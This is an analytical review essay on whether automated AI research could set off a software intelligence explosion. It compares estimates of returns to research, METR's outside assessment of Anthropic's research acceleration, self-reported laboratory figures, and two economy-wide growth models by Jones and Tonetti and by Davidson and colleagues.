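*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) compares how fast efficiency doubled in several fields of software with how fast research input grew. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Thomas Houlden, 2025) bases its estimate on computer vision. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studies computer chess, which has a long and consistent record of playing strength. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates language models and computer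 vision separately. The last column of the table gives the φ that each central estimate implies if λ is one.

| Estimate | What it measured | r | Range | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of software | None given | 1 to 4 | 0 to 0.75 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.17 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | −0.20 |
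| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 0.47 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 0.21 |
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency, mainly inference | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.07 |

All these estimates are well above the US economy's overall return of about one third, so ideas in software seem to get harder to find more slowly than ideas in general. But most of the ranges include a return of one, and the estimates are not independent, because they share some data and methods.

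*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also sets out several weaknesses that these estimates share. Existing estimates for AI measure the efficiency of training, and the return for inference could be quite different. The data come from years when compute grew very fast, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from research.

Some improvements help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. This explains why one of the efficiency estimates is so low. The innovations in that study made training about 6,900 times as efficient from 2012 to 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit grows with scale, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 from the other changes.

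Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit that depends on training compute. In that case, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would stop making progress soon after its compute stopped growing. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation, that researchers may have looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected more compute. With a fixed supply, researchers might look for different algorithms.

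### How strong the feedback is now

The two returns describe the long run, when AI does most of the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how strong the feedback is today. For each route by which better algorithms speed up the search for further algorithms, they multiply the elasticities along the route, then add the products. If the sum exceeds one, acceleration is self-sustaining.

Their baseline model has two routes. Existing algorithms affect the search directly, with elasticity φ. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. If v is the effect of algorithms on capability and u is the effect of capability on research effort, the condition is

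φ + λuv > 1

If φ is below one, this is the same as r × u × v > 1. Longer routes through the wider economy are also possible, such as AI revenue paying for more chips.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They set r to one because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs each seem to have tripled every year. Doubling the compute of a training run adds about 4.5 points to the index, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as much. The feedback therefore sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, a gain of about 15% per point.

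For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Studies from about that time found no clear productivity gain from AI. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that its models made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken nearly a twelvefold gain.

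The 9% is probably too high. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that it provided little evidence of overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. Engineers' productivity is also only one part of research. If salaries make up a third of research costs and σ is one, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by about 60%, or 3% per point.

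But the 15% threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would double r and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the rough 9% would be enough.

Cunningham and colleagues warn that the gain per point is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. An average over 16 points therefore understates the effect of the latest ones. In a note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say that they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. They are least certain about the effect of more capable AI on the speed of algorithmic progress.

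The feedback can be below the threshold today even if long-run returns are above one. While people still do most of the research, better AI adds little to total research, but its effect grows as it takes over more tasks.

### An outside estimate of the speed-up

Newer evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave outside researchers access to its internal data and staff. Scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with wide uncertainty, and none of it to faster growth in training compute.

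If larger training runs account for about half of normal progress and kept their old pace, software progress must have become about 2.7 times as fast to produce this result. This large change does not establish that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because a level effect would also speed up progress at first. Self-sustaining acceleration would require growth to keep speeding up with staff and chips held fixed.

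Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure they had given for an earlier model a few months before. Under Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a doubling would pass the threshold if the newer model scored less than 4.5 points higher than the earlier one. But METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence, and they cover individual productivity rather than the company's.

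The index also has limits. It covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding. Outsiders cannot check this finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a reply quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say by how much.

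### Laboratories' own figures

OpenAI and Anthropic have published other figures on automated research, and those in the table are all self-reported. Some appear in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, and others in eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The share of work that Claude leads comes from a September 2026 Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development.

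| Self-reported figure | Company | Quantity it could inform | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share of research compute used for coding inference grew 100-fold in six months | OpenAI | Share of research spending that goes to AI labour | No starting level |
| Claude led 26% of AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic | Automated share, β | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |
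| Engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic | Efficiency on automated tasks | Counts lines, not their value |
| Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for 2025 models | Anthropic | Efficiency on tasks that need judgement | Covers selected decisions |
| More than half of successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human help | OpenAI | The time horizon at which a task counts as automated | Covers only successful tasks |
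| Human code review has become the constraint | Anthropic | Which factor limits research today | Not a measurement |

The second row gives a rough check on the capability return. If the human share fell from about 100% to 74% in six months, it shrank at about 0.6 a year. The calculation from time horizons gave 1.16 a year, even without the effect of larger training runs. If better software again accounts for 46% of the change, the Anthropic figure implies an r_C of only about 0.8. This may be too low, because AI can do more tasks than a company lets it lead, and six months is a short period. Still, it is a reason to doubt that capability is safely above its threshold.

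OpenAI's figure on human help supports the same conclusion. A task that AI completes with help still takes some of a researcher's time, so the horizon at which AI no longer needs people is shorter than the horizon at which it usually succeeds.

The rise in coding inference could show how heavily research effort depends on AI labour if OpenAI also published the level of that inference. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one more point on the capabilities index is equivalent to having 15–30% more AI researchers. The gain in research effort is this percentage times the share of research spending that goes to running them. Even at 30%, that share would have to be at least about half for the gain to reach the 15% threshold.

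More code does not necessarily mean more research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only by a limited factor. The limit is two if engineers originally spent half their time on other work. An eightfold rise therefore means either that the other work was not a strict bottleneck, in which case σ is higher than a strict bottleneck implies, or that much of the additional code adds little, in which case the eightfold figure overstates efficiency.

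OpenAI also reported that experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026. As eWeek notes, the company's compute had grown substantially, so the record does not show how much AI agents contributed.

Public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on such voluntary and patchy releases, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies track how researchers spend their time, which would help to measure the automated share, and what share of research spending goes to capital, which would show whether spending is moving towards compute or towards people. Epoch AI suggests a common list of AI research tasks, modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Laboratories could then report the automated share directly, so nobody would have to infer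 it from the lengths of 15 tasks.

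## Two calibrated models of the whole economy, and why they disagree

Two models from 2026 give very different timelines for the effect of automated research on the whole economy. In the model by Jones and Tonetti, US growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. In both models, ideas get harder to find and higher output pays for more research.

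### Growth accounting by task

Jones and Tonetti first model the past. In their model of production, machines and people have separate productivities at each task, and these can change over time. A third term covers everything else that affects output, such as product quality or resources stuck in the wrong firms.

Since the gain from automating a task comes only afterwards, as machines improve faster than people, productivity growth has two parts:

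productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The baseline is how fast people get better at their tasks, plus the "everything else" term. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people, in percentage points a year. Only automated tasks benefit from this lead, so it is weighted by capital's share of income.

Official statistics don't report either part directly, but they can be used to set limits on both. The multiplier on labour grows because the baseline improves and because automation concentrates people on fewer tasks. In US private business, this multiplier grew by 2.3% a year between 1950 and 2023, while machines took over about 1.7% of people's remaining tasks each year. At σ = 0.3, the concentration of labour contributed at least 1.7/(1−0.3), or 2.4 points, which leaves at most −0.1% a year for the baseline. Total productivity grew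 by 1.2% a year and capital received 35% of income, so the machines' lead was at least 3.6 points, calculated from unrounded figures.

The phrase "at least" depends on the assumption, discussed earlier, that firms first automate tasks that use a lot of labour. The table gives the results by sector. Its last column is the share of productivity growth that would not have occurred if firms had stopped automating tasks after the first year.

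| Sector and period | Productivity growth per year | Baseline, at most | Machines' lead, at least | Growth lost without further automation, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950–2023 | 1.2% | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture, 1950–2021 | 3.3% | 1.5% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers and electronics, 1987–2017 | 12.8% | 9.0% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, 1987–2017 | 1.7% | −0.5% | 5.5 points | 57% |
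| Retail trade, 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 0.2% | 8.5 points | 50% |
| Software and publishing, 1987–2017 | 1.8% | 0.0% | 3.8 points | 50% |

A baseline near zero would mean people have hardly improved at individual tasks in seventy years. Jones and Tonetti find this plausible, because the statistics already remove the effect of longer schooling. Without a computer, a graduate today is probably not much better at inverting a matrix than a graduate was in 1950.

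### What freezing automation would have cost

For the last column, Jones and Tonetti keep the first year's list of automated tasks but let machines and people improve at their actual rates. With σ below one, spending then moves towards the tasks that people still do. In private business, capital's share of income was 42% in 2023. Without further automation after 1950, it would have fallen almost to zero, so machines' faster improvement would have applied to an ever smaller part of the economy.

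The loss is smaller in most individual sectors partly because their calculations start in 1987, so the loss has less time to build up. The 87% is an accounting result, not a prediction of what a ban on automation would do, because the calculation holds all rates of improvement fixed. Firms that could not automate more tasks would have directed their research elsewhere, perhaps towards tools that make people more productive.

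Two inputs matter a great deal, as the results for private business show.

| Assumption | Baseline, at most | Machines' lead, at least | Growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.2 points | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 (main estimate) | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9% | 6.2 points | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | 1.1% | 0.1 points | No figure given |

A loss of 134% means that productivity would have fallen. The last row is more troubling, because the speed of automation is an AI model's estimate. If the true speed was half as high, we could conclude from the data only that the lead was at least 0.1 points, though it could have been much larger.

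Jones and Tonetti have already revised their results once. In the January 2026 version, they estimated that the machines' lead was 5 points or more and that the lost growth amounted to essentially all growth. They called the use of ChatGPT to estimate the speed of automation the "weak link" in their results. The figures here come from the March version unless stated otherwise.

### A model in which ideas drive automation

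Earlier sections mostly took the speed of automation, θ, as given. Jones and Tonetti let ideas determine it. Ideas come from research spending, R, which is a fixed share of output:

Ȧ = cR^λ A^φ

Here c is a constant, λ is 1 and φ is −2. The population grows by 1% a year, and σ is 0.3. Research uses the same final product as consumption and investment, so automating the production of goods automates research to the same extent. The model therefore has no separate AI sector.

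A 1% rise in the stock of ideas makes machines 4.13% more productive at every automated task and people 0.5% more productive at the tasks they do. Jones and Tonetti chose the growth of human productivity, 0.5% a year, by judgement rather than measurement. The model ranks tasks by how good machines naturally are at them. The shape of this ranking comes from matching the automated share of tasks and capital's share of income in 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023.

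Firms automate a task when the machine's advantage over a person exceeds the cost of machines relative to wages, so better machines and higher wages both lead firms to automate more tasks. The remaining human tasks then limit production less, output rises, and the same share of output buys more research. That research produces more ideas, which improve machines again.

Historical data cannot show what happens to the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti therefore simulate three endings: people keep 3% of tasks forever, machines approach the last task without ever reaching it, or machines take over every task at a finite date. They also use two rates of machine improvement, one that matches private business as a whole and one that matches the computer industry.

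| | AI continues the past | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead at the start | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Gain in machine productivity from 1% more ideas | 4.13% | 9.96% |
| Economic growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If people keep 3% of tasks | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% |
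| If machines approach the last task | Growth rises towards 19% | Infinite income before 2060 |
| If machines take over every task | Infinite income, but no visible difference for 75 years | Infinite income before 2060 |

If AI continues past trends, income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. Slides that Jones presented in May 2026 contain slightly faster paths, in which this gain is 15% and growth in the computer-industry case reaches 13% by 2040.

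In these simulations, the "everything else" term starts at −0.6% a year to fit the historical data, and Jones and Tonetti let this drag fade slowly to zero. This would eventually add at least 0.6 percentage points to growth, about as much as the whole rise from 2% to 2.5%. They do not say how fast the drag fades, so readers cannot tell how much of the early acceleration comes from automation and how much from the fading of this unexplained drag.

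Second, the fast case is less extreme than its description as an economy that grows like the computer industry. It copies the machines' 9.5-point lead in that industry but leaves out the baseline of up to 9% a year, which accounts for most of the industry's productivity growth. The simulation also starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, twice the historical trend, so its dates are better read as years since such a regime began than as calendar forecasts.

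### Why the acceleration is slow

Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback in one number. They write it as a capital Φ, and it appears here as D to keep it apart from φ:

D = [λ/(1−φ)] × [e_L + e_K × s_K/(1−s_K)]

Here e_L and e_K are the percentages by which people and machines become more productive when ideas rise by 1%, and s_K is capital's long-run share of income. The formula applies to the case where machines approach the last task without reaching it.

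In the slower case, s_K settles at about 0.36. The second bracket is then 0.5 + 4.13 × 0.57, or about 2.86, so 1% more ideas eventually raises output per person by 2.86%, including the effect of extra capital. The first bracket is one third, the return to research. Multiplying them gives D = 0.95. A 1% rise in output thus pays for research that eventually raises output by another 0.95%, and each round of feedback is slightly smaller than the one before. With a growing population, growth settles at

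nD/(1−D) = 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 19% a year

This long-run rate is very sensitive to D because D is close to one. It would be 9% if D were 0.9 and 49% if D were 0.98. If capital's share of income settled at 38% rather than 36%, D would exceed one and growth would eventually explode. The share was already 42% in 2023. The main calibration in the January version had D above one, but its simulated income for 2060 was only a few percent higher than in the March version. The slow growth over the next few decades is therefore a more robust result than the long-run rate or the absence of a singularity.

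Growth approaches the long-run rate slowly because each round of feedback takes decades. If research spending rises permanently by 1% in an economy where it grows by 3% a year, half of the eventual gain in ideas arrives after about 23 years (ln 2/0.03). The extra output then funds more research, whose results take just as long to arrive.

Jones and Tonetti give most of the credit for the slow pace to weak links, their term for tasks that are essential and hard to replace. They relate D to historical data through an approximation:

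D ≈ [improvement of people + θ/(1−σ)] / growth of output

With 0.5% for people, θ at 1.7%, σ at 0.3 and output growth of 3%, D is about 1. Lowering σ to 0.1 reduces D to 0.8, and raising σ to 0.5 increases D to 1.3, so stronger complementarity does weaken the feedback. But even a D of 1.3 would not bring a singularity soon. When D exceeds one, a quantity that initially grows at rate g becomes infinite after roughly 1/[(D−1)g] years, which is 167 years for D = 1.3 and g = 2%.

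For the computer-industry case, where D is 2.06 and growth starts at 4.2%, the same formula gives about 23 years. The full simulation gives nearly 40, because the tasks people still do hold back growth until machines have taken over almost all of them.

### Why φ = −2 is not the reason

A φ of −2 looks like an obvious cause of slow growth, but in this model it has no effect of its own. To see why, define U = A^(1−φ) and differentiate it, using λ = 1:

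U̇ = (1−φ) A^(−φ) Ȧ = (1−φ) cR

The stock of ideas no longer appears on the right side of the equation. U adds up research spending, whatever the value of φ. Machine productivity is proportional to A^(e_K), which equals U^(e_K/(1−φ)), and human productivity works the same way. φ and the productivity exponents therefore affect output only through these ratios.

If φ were 0.5 instead of −2, the same growth in research spending would imply that ideas had grown by 6% a year rather than 1%. e_K would then have to be 0.69 rather than 4.13 to match the same record of machine improvement. The ratio e_K/(1−φ) would still be 1.38, and every simulated path of income would be unchanged.

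The ratio itself is not low. Doubling cumulative research multiplies machine productivity by 2^1.38, or 2.6, in the slower case and by about ten in the faster one. The exponent of 1.38 is within the range of central estimates for AI software reported earlier, from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. The comparison is loose because the 1.38 relates the productivity of all kinds of machines to research across the whole economy.

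### Research sectors that improve each other

Davidson and colleagues divide the economy's research into sectors connected by an innovation network. Better technology in one sector makes research in others more productive, and automation strengthens these connections. For example, better AI software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers who improve the software. There is also an economic feedback, because higher output finances more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two feedbacks together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

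With several sectors, the strength of this feedback is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of effects that each technology has on every other. For example, suppose an economy has two sectors, software and chips, and the quantity of AI labour is proportional to software quality multiplied by chip quality. Machines do all software research, where the return to research is 0.9. They do only 5% of chip research, but the return there is 5, which corresponds to the φ of 0.8 estimated from Moore's law. For now, let σ equal one.

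A 1% improvement in either technology provides 1% more AI labour. This raises software research by 1% and chip research by 0.05%. Multiplying each increase by the sector's return gives the eventual improvement:

| | From 1% better software | From 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Software eventually improves by | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Chips eventually improve by | 0.25% | 0.25% |

If software improves by 0.9% and chips by 0.25%, AI labour rises by the sum, 1.15%. In the next round, software improves by 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035% and chips by 0.25 × 1.15 = 0.2875%. Both gains grow by the same factor, 1.15, which is the dominant eigenvalue. Because it exceeds one, each round of gains is larger than the last and growth accelerates to a singularity.

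Neither sector could do this alone. Without any automation of chip research, the feedback would be 0.9 and growth would fade. In general, if each sector's effect on itself is below one, the dominant eigenvalue exceeds one when

bc > (1−a)(1−d)

where a and d are the sectors' effects on themselves and b and c their effects on each other. In the example, 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 is greater than 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The cross-effects are strong enough to make up for what each sector lacks.

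The economic feedback enlarges all four numbers. Computers account for about 3% of business income, so making them 1% better raises output by roughly 0.03%. If spending on every research input rises by the same 0.03%, each effect on software becomes 0.9 × 1.03 = 0.93 and each effect on chips becomes 5 × 0.08 = 0.4. The dominant eigenvalue rises from 1.15 to 1.33. Most of the increase comes from chips, where the return to research is high. The calculation assumes that money can buy more of every input, including researchers, at a constant price.

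These values are illustrative, whereas Davidson and colleagues calibrate their simulation, which they call simple, to trends in AI progress. But the example helps show how as little as 5% automation outside software could affect the outcome. If software research is already near the threshold, a small contribution from another field can push the whole network over it.

### What bottlenecks do to the network

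The example assumed that automating 5% of chip research would help indefinitely, which requires σ to be at least one. With σ = 0.3, the human work on the other 95% would soon limit progress. If automated tasks account for 5% of the cost of chip research, the ceiling formula from earlier gives a maximum gain of (1/0.95)^0.43, or about 2%, even from unlimited AI labour. The feedback between the sectors would almost disappear, leaving software at 0.9 on its own.

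The result of Davidson and colleagues survives such bottlenecks only if machines take over further tasks fast enough. In the two-sector example, the dominant eigenvalue exceeds one if chips eventually improve by more than 0.1% for each 1% of additional AI labour. The return to chip research is 5, so the input to that research has to rise by more than 0.02%. People are now the scarce factor, so this increase must come from C. By the earlier formula for C, the human share of tasks at σ = 0.3 has to fall by more than 0.02% × 0.7 = 0.014% for each 1% of additional AI labour.

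If AI labour grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year, roughly the pace at which AI software has become more efficient, the human share of chip research has to shrink by at least 1.4% a year. This initial requirement is modest, below the 1.7% estimated for US private business.

Automation has to speed up later, because the required rate rises with the growth rate of AI labour. When AI labour grows twice as fast, the human share has to shrink by 2.8% a year. If it kept shrinking by 1.4%, chip research would grow at a steady rate and, eventually, so would software. A singularity therefore requires automation outside software to keep accelerating, including in tasks that involve factories and physical experiments. The calculation also assumes that chip laboratories have enough equipment. If they don't, equipment rather than people would limit their progress.

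### Where the two models differ

| | Jones and Tonetti | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Research sectors | One, using the same product as the rest of the economy | Several, which raise each other's productivity |
| Exponent on existing knowledge, φ | −2 for the whole economy | Diminishing returns to ideas |
| Elasticity between tasks, σ | 0.3 | Main result without bottlenecks; survives them if automation is fast enough |
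| Speed of automation | Starts at 1.7% or about 4% of human tasks a year and then responds to ideas | Set by assumption in the simulation |
| End point of automation | 97% of tasks, just under 100%, or 100% | All software research and 5% elsewhere |
| Growth of machine productivity | About 4% or 10% a year at the start | Follows trends in AI progress |
| Effect of output on research spending | Research gets a fixed share of output | Higher output finances further research |
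| Result | Growth of 2.5% by 2075, or infinite income before 2060 | Singularity within six years |

The last channel cannot explain much of the gap, since both models include it. Nor can φ explain the slowness of Jones and Tonetti's path, because their calibration cancels its effect. The starting speed matters far more. The formula for the time to a singularity makes this visible if g is the growth rate of cumulative research:

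| Strength of feedback | Research grows by 3% a year | Research grows at a continuous rate of 86% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | 175 years | 6 years |
| 2.06 | 31 years | 1 year |

The 3% is the growth rate of output, and hence of research spending, in Jones and Tonetti's slower case. The 86% is the recent growth rate of staff at leading AI laboratories. A feedback of 1.19, only 19% above the threshold, produces a singularity in six years at 86% growth and in 175 years at 3%. Raising the feedback from 1.19 to 2.06 shortens the wait by a factor of less than six, while raising the growth rate from 3% to 86% shortens it by a factor of almost 29.

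This formula covers a single sector and reproduces neither simulation in full, but it suggests that most of the gap between 2032 and 2060, or between 2060 and never, comes from whether a fast-growing sector sets the pace for the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti average AI research with everything else, so their feedback starts from ordinary economic growth. In a network model, software can start from its own much higher growth rate and speed up other fields if its links to them are strong enough.

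The strength of the links depends on σ and on further automation, as the chip example showed. We cannot determine it from Jones and Tonetti's data, which measure automation within each industry but not how better software changes the speed of research in, say, chip manufacturing or medicine. We cannot determine it from trends in AI progress either, since they describe the fast sector and come from years when its staff and compute were growing rapidly.

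The two results also concern partly different things, since AI technology could improve explosively while GDP hardly responded at first. Even infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2% at σ = 0.5. Explosive growth of the whole economy would require machines to relieve bottlenecks outside software, in research and in the production of goods.

### Published objections

Jones and Tonetti briefly mention the rival approach, listing a 2025 draft by Davidson and colleagues among works that show theoretical possibilities. They name their own use of industry data as the main difference. Using those data is an advantage for explaining the past, but less of one for predicting a future in which AI research behaves unlike any industry in the sample.

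*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to weak links, which economists regard as serious constraints on growth. The calculations above only partly support this. Weak links determine whether fast progress in AI reaches the rest of the economy, but a model without a separate AI sector would start slowly at any plausible σ.

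*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post Bayesian Investor wrote after one of Jones's talks, challenges his results more directly. It predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger accepts the model but disputes its inputs, arguing that the industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect general-purpose AI, and that robots should be able to do general human labour by about 2030. After that, the blogger argues, the remaining weak links would be things like energy rather than people, and σ would no longer matter.

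The point about the data is fair, since a slow trend up to 2023 is weak evidence about a technology that spread afterwards. The claim about σ goes too far, because if energy is essential and hard to replace, a low σ limits growth just as it does when people are essential. Bayesian Investor also attributes Jones's slow growth almost entirely to σ rather than the speed of automation. But by the approximation for D, doubling the speed of automation raises D from about 1 to 1.8, while raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 raises it only to 1.3. The forecast for robots matters most, and the post supports it mainly by extending METR's measurements of computer-based tasks to physical work.

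Meanwhile, σ has moved in the opposite direction from the one critics would prefer. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports that Jones's summer 2026 essay puts the gain from replacing all cognitive labour, assumed to be half of the economy's inputs, at 19% of GDP. The ceiling formula gives 19% when σ is 0.2, the value Bayesian Investor also attributes to the model, and 35% when σ is 0.3. Conversable Economist, whose author edits the journal that published the essay, agrees that the effect on total growth will be modest for a decade or two, but adds that faster medical research could matter more to people than any change in GDP.

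Jones had addressed timing in his slides two months before the blog post. He allows that growth could explode, but slowly, and gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after the 2005 robot-car race held by DARPA, the US defence research agency. He also expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.
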